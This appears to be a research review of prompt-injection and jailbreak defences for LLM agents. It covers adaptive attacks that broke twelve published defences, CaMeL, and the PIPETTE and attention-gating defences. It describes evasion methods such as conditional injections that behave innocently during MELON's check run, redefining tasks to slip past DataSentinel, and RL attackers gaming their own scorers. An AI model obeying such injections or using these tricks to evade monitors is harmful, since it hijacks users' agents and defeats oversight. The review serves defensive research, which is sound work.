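In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues released a study testing twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to them. The 14 researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and the study appeared in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference. They tested ten defences against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt, some train the model further, some use a separate model to filter out attacks, and some rely on keeping a secret from the attacker.

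### How the attackers searched

For each defence, the team chose the kind of attack they expected to work best. They used GCG only once, because they consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable. Otherwise they relied on reinforcement learning, an automated search and human attackers.

The reinforcement-learning attacker worked in sessions of five rounds. In each round it wrote an attack, received the defended model's reply and a score, and used both to write the next attack. The session's result was the best of the five scores. The team ran 32 independent sessions per task, 160 attempts in total, and updated the attacker's weights with GRPO, as in RL-Hammer. The attacker was a closed model without safety training, and it was given the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

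Failed attacks could receive different scores. For StruQ, for example, the score measured how likely the model was to print the attacker's phrase. Scoring attacks this way avoids the sparse rewards that hold back attackers such as RL-Hammer, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

The automated search used a genetic algorithm. It kept a pool of injections and repeatedly showed some of them, with their results, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote eight new versions at a time. The search tried these on the defended agent, and another language model graded them from 1 to 10. To keep the pool varied, the search stored the best injection for each of many combinations of length and diversity. It sent at most 800 queries for each of 80 test cases from AgentDojo.

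### The results

Most of the earlier results in the table come from the defences' designers, but those for prompt sandwiching and the four filters come from Nasr and colleagues, who ran AgentDojo's standard fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The new results for Spotlighting, sandwiching and the filters also come from tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Earlier success rate | New attack | New success rate |
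|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | below 2% | Search | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | Search | 95% |
| RPO | 0% to 6% | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | 0% to 6% | Gradient (GCG) | 96% |
| Circuit breakers | 4% | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | 1% or less (hand-written attacks) | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | 15% | Search | 90% |
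| PromptGuard | 26% | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | 0% | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | 28% | Search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | missed at most 7% of injections | Reinforcement learning | evaded in every case |
| MELON | 1% | Search, design unknown | 76% |
| MELON | 1% | Search, design known | 95% |

A static test can make even an undefended model look secure. The standard attack never succeeded against undefended GPT-5 Mini, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases.

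### Instructions added to the prompt

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three ways to mark untrusted text so that a model can recognise it. The simplest puts special symbols before and after the text, the second puts a symbol between the words, and the third encodes the text. In their tests on GPT models, Spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. But all 1,000 test documents contained variations of one simple attack, which told the model to reply with a keyword.

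Nasr and colleagues seem to have tested the version with symbols around the text, which Hines and colleagues had advised against because an attacker who learns the symbols can insert them too. The 99% may therefore overstate how badly the other two versions would do. Google tried a version that inserts a marker every eight characters. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, this version worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack's key phrases. If so, an attacker could look for phrases that still work when broken up.

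Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Like Spotlighting, it assumes that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. The search found injections that presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in that task. Repeating the request does not help against these injections, and might even make the model more likely to take the extra step.

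Nasr and colleagues conclude that neither Spotlighting nor sandwiching adds any robustness. On three of the four models they tried, the search succeeded in at least 95% of cases, which fits this conclusion. On GPT-5 Mini, however, Spotlighting cut the success rate from 75% to 47%, and sandwiching cut it to 69%. The search's results vary a lot between runs, so some of this may be chance, but Spotlighting may have made the search less effective on that model.

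The third prompting defence, from Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, uses a search like GCG's on the defender's side. Robust Prompt Optimization, or RPO, looks for a 20-token string $p$ that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and the developer adds this string to every prompt. The search solves

$$\min_{p}\; L_{\text{safe}}(x^* \oplus p), \qquad x^* = \arg\min_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)} L_{\text{adv}}(x' \oplus p).$$

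$L_{\text{safe}}$ is low when a refusal is likely, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when a harmful reply is likely, and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of jailbreaks for request $x$. The string should therefore protect against the worst jailbreak in the set. But the set Zhou and colleagues used contained only GCG, PAIR and a collection of hand-written prompts. Even in their own tests, 70% of the hand-written jailbreaks still worked on Vicuna.

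Zhou and colleagues also ran GCG against the finished defence, and it succeeded on 1% of requests to Vicuna and none to Llama 2. In Nasr and colleagues' test, GCG succeeded on 96%. The two teams used different requests, and probably different models and amounts of computation, but the gap is another sign that a failed GCG run is weak evidence that a defence works.

### Training on known attacks

StruQ and Meta SecAlign train a model to ignore injected instructions in example inputs, in the hope that it will also ignore new ones. StruQ also stops attackers from faking its boundary between prompt and data, but the reinforcement-learning attacker got around this by imitating a system message in ordinary words. GCG had already succeeded against StruQ on more than half of inputs.

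Meta SecAlign increased the number of queries needed to find an attack but barely reduced the success rate. The search succeeded in every case against the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, with a median of 14 queries, and in 96% of cases against Meta's defended version, with a median of 37.

Nasr and colleagues compare these results with adversarial training on images, which also failed when the trainer used a fixed set of attacks.

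The paper puts circuit breakers in the same group, although they target harmful output rather than particular attacks. The attacker still got harmful replies to every HarmBench request.

### Filters that read text out of context

Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google. All four rely on malicious text looking different from ordinary text. A jailbreak may have to mention something harmful, but an injection can be a request for an action that would be normal in another setting. For example, a request to email a colleague before a meeting could be an attack or a real reminder, and a filter given only that text cannot distinguish between them.

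The search also received each filter's verdict and confidence score, so it could see which changes made an injection look less suspicious.

Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks, though some filters stopped more than others in their tests. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard fixed attack succeeded in 30% of cases without a defence. PIGuard cut this to 0% and Protect AI to 15%, but PromptGuard cut it only to 26% and Model Armor to 28%. The two more effective filters also reduced benign utility the most, each lowering it from 74% to 39%.

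### Secrets the attacker did not need

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) sends untrusted text to a separate detection model, with an instruction to repeat a secret key and ignore the text. If the model does not repeat the key, it has probably followed an instruction in the text, so the defence flags the text. Liu, Jia and colleagues trained the detection model to be especially easy to hijack. They assumed attackers would know everything about the system except the key.

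An attacker can succeed without learning the key if the injected text changes what the main model does while the detection model still repeats the key. Nasr and colleagues rewarded their attacker for doing both, and it learned to redefine the user's task. For example, when the user asked whether a message was positive or negative, the injected text made the main model decide whether it was spam. The main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. Liu, Jia and colleagues had found their detector weaker when the attacker's task was the same as the user's. This attack may have exploited a similar weakness by making two different tasks look alike.

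*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, such as summarising the data. If both runs make similar tool calls, those calls probably came from the data rather than the user, so MELON stops the agent. Against four fixed attacks on GPT-4o, it cut their average success rate from 16% to 0.24%. It also roughly doubled the cost of model calls and reduced benign utility from 80% to 68%.

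MELON works only if a hijacked agent does the same thing whatever the user asked for. Nasr and colleagues' search found injections that took effect in the real run but not in MELON's second run, and these succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B. When the team added a description of how MELON worked to the search, it soon began to produce conditional injections, which instruct the agent to behave innocently if its task is to summarise, and the success rate rose to 95%.

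Zhu, Yang and colleagues also propose a version with a mathematical guarantee, which averages the similarity over $n$ runs with different neutral requests. If the average similarity under attack is expected to be $\mu$ and the alarm threshold is $\theta$, the chance of missing an attack is at most

$$e^{-2n(\mu-\theta)^2}.$$

With $\mu = 0.7$, $\theta = 0.5$ and 100 runs, the bound is about 0.03%. But it holds only if $\mu$ is above $\theta$ and the runs are independent. An injection that acts only on the user's real task lowers the similarity in all the other runs at once. If $\mu$ falls below $\theta$, adding more runs makes a miss more likely.

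### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attempted 40 challenges. Contestants wrote text that the platform inserted into an AgentDojo agent's data, then watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Shorter successful attacks scored more points, which encouraged people to keep refining their attacks.

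Nasr and colleagues report that the contestants beat every challenge. A few challenges have a published success rate of 0.0%, so either successes there were too rare to show after rounding or the claim is slightly too strong.

The search had attempted 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each of them, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours people, because it pools the efforts of up to several hundred contestants and gives the search a single run. Only three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, about two more combinations than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest therefore shows that automated search misses attacks that a crowd can find, but not that a typical expert does better than the search. GPT-Red, a trained attacker, has since beaten people in a contest.

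A defence can make successful attacks rarer without stopping them. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the success rate rose from 29% without Spotlighting to 44% with it. Contestants may have learned from the undefended version of the challenge, so the increase does not show that Spotlighting helped them.

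### Errors by automatic judges

The reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes exploited flaws in its own scoring. In one version of the StruQ test, the attacker could choose both the phrase the model had to print and the text around it. It learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score because language models tend to continue a repetition. The higher score was not evidence of a weakness in StruQ.

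The attacks on RPO and circuit breakers used a score from HarmBench's classifier, a model that an attacker can fool, so Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand. In the contest, AgentDojo's scoring program sometimes misjudged a submission, and human judges decided the appeals.

### What the success rates can and cannot show

The twelve defences cannot be ranked from these results, because the benchmarks, models and attacks differed. For example, PIGuard's 71% against the search and circuit breakers' 100% against reinforcement learning come from different tasks.

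The attackers also had generous resources, because the aim was to find out whether each defence worked at all. The search often did not need the large budget. Its successful attacks took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence.

The information Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker may matter more. Someone who plants text on a web page will not usually see a filter's confidence score or the agent's replies. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an attacker that learned only whether each injection had worked. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but this attacker succeeded 28% of the time. That is well below the 71% in Nasr and colleagues' study, though the models and tasks were different. Ma and colleagues also point out that the earlier study is hard to repeat exactly because a person often helped create the attacks.

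### Other evidence that adaptation matters

Seven months before Nasr and colleagues published their results, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reported gradient-based attacks that broke eight defences. The researchers adapted the attack to each defence. Against a detector, for instance, they searched for a string that both hijacked the agent and made the detector label the text as safe. One detector caught 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

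Every adapted attack succeeded more than half the time. On an agent built on Llama 3 8B, the original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time even without a defence. Zhan and colleagues had white-box access to two small models and used only 100 test cases, so their results are weak evidence about large closed models, but they do show that gradient attacks can work well on agents when the attacker has the weights.

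The benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) tested larger models without special defences. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another in 21 scenarios, such as persuading a model to reveal a password or accept a rejected paper. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the replies to its earlier attempts, while the defending model started afresh each round.

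| Defending model | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

To separate the effect of learning from that of extra attempts, Jain, Hartmann and Li ran three scenarios with and without a record of earlier rounds. The attacker won 13 of 36 contests with the record and none without it, although it had the same number of attempts in both cases.

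They also tested a prompting defence, a paragraph that tells the model to trust the main task over later additions that contradict it. This cut the success rate of adaptive attacks in six scenarios from 41% to 26%. Attacks that relied on forged authority stopped working in two scenarios, but attacks that extracted a password worked as often as before.

### CaMeL: limiting what an injection can do

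*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted data, that data should not be able to trigger a harmful action. The defence then does not have to recognise an attack. CaMeL, a 2025 system that five members of Nasr's team helped to develop, works this way.

CaMeL builds on Willison's idea of splitting an agent between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a client's address in some meeting notes and send the client a report. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the system, describes the steps:

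1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the address and sends the report.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy and allows or blocks the call.

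An instruction hidden in the notes cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model never sees the notes, but it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The labels let a policy block the report from going to anyone not allowed to read it. Without labels, the split between models offers less protection. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the program then sends.

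CaMeL's guarantee therefore depends on correct labels and well-chosen policies. It covers actions more than content, so an injection could still, for example, produce a false summary. The design also does not defend against jailbreaks, because it treats the user as trusted.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. The first arises when a program changes a variable only if a secret condition is true, such as a bank balance being above some limit. CaMeL labels the variable secret if the change happens but otherwise leaves it public, so an unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. The second is that CaMeL can rerun a program after a policy blocks it. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated runs can reveal the rest. These gaps may be hard to exploit for an attacker who cannot write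 the program, but they show that CaMeL lacks a complete proof of security.

The protection also has practical drawbacks. Garby and colleagues report that switching on the policy checks halved CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their own agent, which has machine-checked security proofs, did about as well with its checks on as CaMeL did with its checks off, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. Some of CaMeL's loss may therefore be avoidable, although Nasr and colleagues had excluded the banking tasks as less realistic. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than filters and prompting defences. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), developers also have to document the format of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes its program before it sees any output.

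Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL, because in most of their test cases an injection could not have changed the plan. They suggest testing such systems on tasks where the next step depends on the data. For example, if a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, no model can write the full plan without reading the list. Such requests also cause problems for other defences. All nine of MELON's false alarms on GPT-4o came from tasks that required the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the data determine the action.

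## PIPETTE: why more successful attacks can train a weaker defence

Developers use automated attackers to find an agent's weaknesses and to produce training data. They save every injection that works and train the agent to resist them. An attacker that succeeds more often finds more of these injections. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested the assumption that this larger collection trains a better defence, using RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both train an attacker policy with GRPO.

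### A bigger collection and a weaker agent

The practice tasks came from AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks that take many steps. He et al. used 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and ran each attacker against Qwen3-4B for 250 training steps. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the combinations and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282, although its settings gave it twice as many attempts.

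They then retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection by reinforcement learning. The agent got a reward of 1 if it finished the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. The test used 40 tasks from AgentDojo and three attacks not used in training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the markers between turns of a chat. TAP is a search in which a language model writes several variations of each promising injection and drops those that score badly. The third was the genetic search that Nasr and colleagues had used. The worst-case success rate (the highest of the three) was 47.5% against the agent trained on PISmith's injections and 27.5% against the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

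These rates amount to 19 and 11 tasks out of 40. If the two results were independent samples, a 95% interval for the gap would be

$$0.475-0.275 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.475\times 0.525}{40}+\frac{0.275\times 0.725}{40}} \approx 0.20 \pm 0.21,$$

or roughly −1 to 41 percentage points. The samples are not really independent, because both agents faced the same tasks. If all 11 tasks were also among the 19, the agents would differ on eight tasks, all in the same direction, and chance alone would produce that less than 1% of the time. If the two groups of tasks did not overlap at all, chance would produce a gap this large about 20% of the time. The totals do not reveal which is closer to the truth. Neither calculation allows for luck in the training itself, and a different random seed might have changed the outcome on several tasks.

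Because each search can run the agent about 250 times per task, He and colleagues also kept only tasks on which a fixed attack had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B. These tasks are unusually vulnerable, so the rates don't indicate how often attacks would succeed on AgentDojo as a whole.

They repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and with supervised training, in which the agent learns to copy the actions it would have taken on clean data. On Llama, PISmith's collection again led to the higher worst-case rate, by one task with reinforcement learning and two with supervised training. On Qwen3-4B with supervised training, it led to the lower rate, by one task.

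So the agent trained on PISmith's injections did worse in three of the four set-ups. If each set-up were a coin toss, it would do worse in at least three about 31% of the time, so this is weak evidence that PISmith's injections make worse training data. The results are stronger evidence against the original assumption, because PISmith broke twice as many tasks on Qwen3-4B but its collection brought no clear benefit there. The Llama results barely test that assumption, since the two attackers had similar success rates there (27% and 25%).

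### Why attackers repeat themselves

He and colleagues attribute the result partly to mode collapse. A policy receives the same reward for an old trick as for a new one, so training favours whatever already works. Suppose one strategy, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, works on 60% of attempts, and an untried one would work on 5%. The first receives twelve times as much reward per attempt, so GRPO makes it more common. This hardly matters to a tester who only wants to know whether the agent is vulnerable, but a developer may end up with thousands of versions of one attack, and an agent trained on them may learn to resist only that one. As Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a vendor's claim to have tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks doesn't show how many of those attacks were the same.

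Rewards for varied wording do not solve this. Two injections can use the same tactic, claiming that the user's task is finished, but one then asks for a bank transfer and the other for a confidential file. They share few words, and their embeddings differ because of the names and account numbers, so a reward based on the text counts them as different attacks. RL-Hammer's policy earned such rewards by making superficial changes. PISmith's entropy bonus shrinks once attacks succeed often, which is when the policy starts to repeat itself.

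Rewards based on text may still be useful. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, an extra training term that favoured varied attacks slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of goal but raised it on unfamiliar ones. With some other settings, the same term made training collapse for reasons the researchers could not explain.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) investigated why jailbreak attackers produce less varied attacks over time. In each round, a 14-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful requests and was rewarded only for success. Tava measured variety by the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request. After 12 rounds, this distance had fallen to 50% of its starting value when the target model stayed the same, and to 89% when Tava kept retraining the target on successful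 attacks, so retraining delayed the loss of variety but did not prevent it. Attacks that resembled earlier successes were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than those that resembled failures, so a policy rewarded for success will keep moving towards them. Tava ran each version only once, and embedding distance can miss repeated strategies, as PISmith and RL-Hammer suggest.

### A dictionary of strategies

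PIPETTE, the remedy from He and colleagues, has one part that finds attacks and another that trains the agent. The attacker gets an extra reward for new strategies, whatever their wording. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had used an early form of this reward in June.

First, a language model reads each successful injection and describes every way in which it redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers. PIPETTE then looks for a dictionary of 32 basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce these lists, by minimising

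$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\Gamma\rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_{k,j} |\Gamma_{kj}|.$$

Each column of $X$ is a description, each column of $D$ is a strategy, and $\Gamma_{kj}$ is the amount of strategy $k$ in description $j$. The first term is small if the combinations of strategies come close to the real descriptions. The second penalises combinations of many strategies, so most entries of $\Gamma$ are zero, which is why the dictionary is called sparse.

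When the policy writes a new injection that works, PIPETTE picks out the strategies that best reproduce its description. A language model then grades how fully those strategies explain the injection. The grade, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the explainability score $E$, and the extra reward is

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{success}}\,(1 - E).$$

A familiar trick in new words might score 1 and earn nothing extra, while a successful injection that scores 0.25 earns 0.75. A failed injection earns nothing, however original, so the policy cannot earn the reward by writing nonsense.

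PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps, keeping the old descriptions and adding new ones that the current dictionary explains poorly. The policy could repeat one new strategy indefinitely if the dictionary were fixed, or return to strategies it had used earlier if the dictionary held only recent attacks.

He and colleagues used the same score to look for mode collapse in the older attackers. They built dictionaries from each attacker's collection as it grew and measured how well these explained ChatInject's injections. RL-Hammer's average score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first 50 steps. PIPETTE's score later reached about 0.60 and 0.77 respectively. This fits their explanation, but the score is a rough measure. A growing collection cannot lose a strategy, so a falling score must come from the way the dictionary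 is built or graded. He and colleagues also did not check the grading model against human judgements, and PIPETTE's policy had trained on rewards from that model.

### Ignoring an injection and finishing the task

Retraining often makes an agent less useful. Supervised training on RL-Hammer's injections cut the share of clean AgentDojo tasks that Llama 3.1 8B completed from 40% to 15%, and reinforcement learning cut it to 30%. Part of the drop under reinforcement learning may come from giving each run a single reward, which is 0 both when the agent obeys the attacker and when it ignores the injection but then gives up on the user's task.

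PIPETTE trains the agent to write out two checks before it acts: whether the latest data contains an instruction, and whether each planned tool call serves what the user asked for. It also gives feedback on individual tokens through self-distillation, in which a model with extra information teaches the same model without it. The extra information is the exact text of the injection, which the developer knows during training. After the agent has responded, the same model computes the probability of each token $y$ in the response twice, once with a note telling it to ignore the injection and once with a note telling it to obey:

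$$r_{\text{token}} = \log \frac{p(y \mid \text{context, note to ignore})}{p(y \mid \text{context, note to obey})}.$$

Suppose a token that starts the attacker's money transfer has a probability of 1% with the first note and 50% with the second. The log of that ratio is about −3.9, so training makes the token less likely. A token that copies a date the user needs from the same email might have probabilities of 60% and 30%, which gives about +0.7. PIPETTE subtracts the batch average, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and adds a tenth of it to the signal for the whole run. Both notes have the same format, because using only one note could reward tokens that merely suit its formatting. The deployed agent gets no note, so it has to learn to act as if it had the first one.

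*SecOPD* (2026) describes an earlier defence with similarly detailed feedback, which comes from a teacher model that sees the data without the injection. On Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith's success rate was 9.0% against this defence, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign.

### Results against fixed and adaptive attacks

He et al. trained four open models on AgentDyn tasks and tested them on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB), using five fixed attacks on each benchmark. The average attack success rate was 0.4% to 2.2% on AgentDojo and 0.5% to 1.8% on ASB. Undefended models had rates of 13% to 47% on AgentDojo. Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD had averages below 1% on both benchmarks, so the fixed attacks showed little difference between the trained defences.

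The adaptive searches showed clearer differences between them. The table gives success rates on the 40 vulnerable tasks, with up to about 250 attempts at each, and benign utility on AgentDojo's 97 clean tasks.

| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic search | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
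| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI's own training only | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

The genetic search hijacked 2 tasks with PIPETTE and 12 with SecOPD, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between PIPETTE and Meta-SecAlign on Llama, 1 hijacked task compared with 5, could be due to chance.

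Both searches used a small model with 4 billion parameters to write the injections. They were iterative-adaptive but not defence-adaptive, so an attacker who plans for PIPETTE's two checks may do better, as happened with MELON.

Some filters block more attacks than PIPETTE but leave the agent able to finish far fewer of the users' tasks. On Qwen3-4B, ChatInject succeeded 0.2% of the time against PromptGuard and 1.4% against PIPETTE. But PromptGuard discards everything it flags, including data the user needs, and the agent finished only 16% of users' tasks under this attack, compared with 58% with PIPETTE. PIPETTE did reduce task completion on Qwen3.6-27B under the genetic search, from 97.5% without a defence to 90%.

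### Better attacks or better training?

To isolate the effect of the attacks, He and colleagues trained agents on all three collections with the same standard methods. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's injections | PISmith's injections | PIPETTE's injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
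| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Training on PIPETTE's injections gave the best defence every time, with 15 hijacked tasks in total, compared with 33 and 43 for the alternatives. PIPETTE's attacker also had the highest success rate and collected the most injections on both models, so a successful attacker can produce good training data.

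The dictionary may not be the only reason for PIPETTE's results. PIPETTE's attacker worked on 12 combinations of task and goal per step, while the other two attackers worked on four. Over 250 steps, it therefore tried each combination about five times, compared with about twice for the others. Running PIPETTE's attacker without the reward for new strategies would be a better test of the dictionary, but He and colleagues do not report doing this.

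The researchers tested the parts of the agent's training separately, using PIPETTE's injections on Qwen3-4B. Reinforcement learning with a single reward per run cut ChatInject's success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%. Adding the two written checks lowered that rate to 2.4% and raised the share of users' tasks finished under attack from 45% to 57%. Adding the feedback on tokens lowered the success rate to 1.4% and raised benign utility from 60.8% to 65.0%, a gain of four tasks out of 97. Most of the protection therefore came from the injections and ordinary reinforcement learning, while the additions mainly helped the agent finish users' tasks.

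Supervised training on PIPETTE's injections made Llama about as secure as the full method did, but Llama then completed 29 of the 97 clean tasks, down from 39 before training. With the full method, it completed 40.

### Two defences tested against retrained attackers

He et al. did not train a new attacker policy against their finished agents. Two groups trained such attackers against their own defences in October 2026, using RL-Hammer's method and 100 test goals from InjecAgent.

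Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, train an agent on its own mistakes. They add injections to records of successful runs and sample three responses from the agent at each step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then writes a short reflection that restates the user's goal, identifies the injection, and explains why the right action is better than the agent's wrong actions and what harm the wrong ones might have caused. The agent learns to write such a reflection and then take the right action.

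Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, change how much attention a model pays to untrusted text. A model computes attention separately in many units called heads, and some heads matter more than others for following instructions. Each head normally turns a score $s_j$ for each token into a share of its attention. Heads of Security multiplies in a learned gate $w$, between 0 and 1, that depends on whether the token is trusted:

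$$a_j = \frac{w_j\, e^{s_j}}{\sum_i w_i\, e^{s_i}}.$$

If a user's request and an injection have equal scores, each gets half of the head's attention. A gate of 1 on the request and 0.1 on the injection changes the split to 91% and 9%. Other heads can still attend to the untrusted text, so the model can still summarise it. For GPT-OSS-20B, Shilov and colleagues trained only 18,432 parameters, using the same data and objective as SecAlign.

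| Model | Undefended | SecAlign or Meta-SecAlign | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.5% | 69.5% | 17.5% (Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning) |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.5% | not tested | 17.0% (Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% (Heads of Security) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% (Heads of Security) |

Both defences did far better than the older ones in the same tests, but the attackers may have been too weak. Wang and colleagues trained theirs for 20 passes through the data, whereas RL-Hammer's original attacker had 40. On Meta-SecAlign-8B, the original attacker reached a 98% success rate. The 20-pass attacker reached 69.5% and was still improving when training ended.

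Sparse rewards limited Shilov and colleagues' attackers. The one trained on GPT-OSS-20B with Heads of Security succeeded on only 3.2% of attempts during training. The 10% in the table comes from an attacker trained on the SecAlign version. When the researchers set GPT-OSS-20B to reason less before acting, an attacker succeeded on 40% of its training attempts and 36% of the test goals. A white-box attack based on *Claudini*'s best method reached a 50% success rate against Heads of Security, but needed about three times as much computation as it did against the undefended model.

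Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning also casts some doubt on the idea that a defence needs a wide range of attacks. Wang and colleagues used no trained attacker and only 38 malicious goals, though they combined these with 750 opening phrases and inserted 285 harmless requests. The defence seems to depend on the discussion of mistakes in the reflections. Without it, the attacker's success rate on Qwen3-8B was 65%, and with no reflections it was 60%, about the same as for the undefended model.

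Each defence lowered utility in some tests. Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning raised the number of clean AgentDojo tasks that Llama 3.1 8B completed from 27 to 36 out of 97, but lowered Qwen3-8B's count from 59 to 50. Heads of Security slightly improved Llama 3.3 70B's benign utility on AgentDojo but cut it from 34% to 18% on AgentDyn. AgentDyn's tasks often require the agent to follow a legitimate instruction in outside data, such as a request to confirm a purchase, and Heads of Security trains the model not to follow any instructions there. It also reduced the share of injections that GPT-OSS-20B flagged to the user in a test with emails, from 11% to 3%.

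### What small open models can show

Researchers can retrain a small open model many times, control which attacks each copy is trained on, and then train a new attacker against the retrained model. This lets them compare two defences on the same model, or check whether a more successful attacker supplies better training data. Few outsiders could do this with a large closed model.

The success rates themselves are a much weaker guide to how other models would fare. The genetic search hijacked the undefended Llama 3.1 8B on only 7 of He and colleagues' 40 tasks, compared with 37 for GPT-OSS-20B, perhaps partly because of Llama's limited skill. Results for the same model can also differ between studies. Llama 3.1 8B completed 40% of clean AgentDojo tasks in He and colleagues' tests and 28% in Wang and colleagues'.

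Attacks found on small models also transfer unpredictably. Shilov and colleagues tested one set of injections, from an attacker trained on a defended GPT-OSS-20B, on closed models. The injections succeeded on 91% of goals against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and on none against Claude Haiku 4.5. Against GPT-5.6-Luna, attackers trained on versions of GPT-OSS-20B reached at most 8%, while one trained on Luna reached 40%.

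The evidence of mode collapse comes from attackers with 4 to 14 billion parameters. A much larger attacker might find more strategies without a special reward, or settle on one even sooner. PIPETTE also collects its attacks only once, from the undefended agent, so it cannot find weaknesses that appear during training. He and colleagues left repeated rounds to future work, and suspected that a hardened agent would give a new attacker too few successes to learn from.

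## GPT-Red: training an attacker and its defenders together

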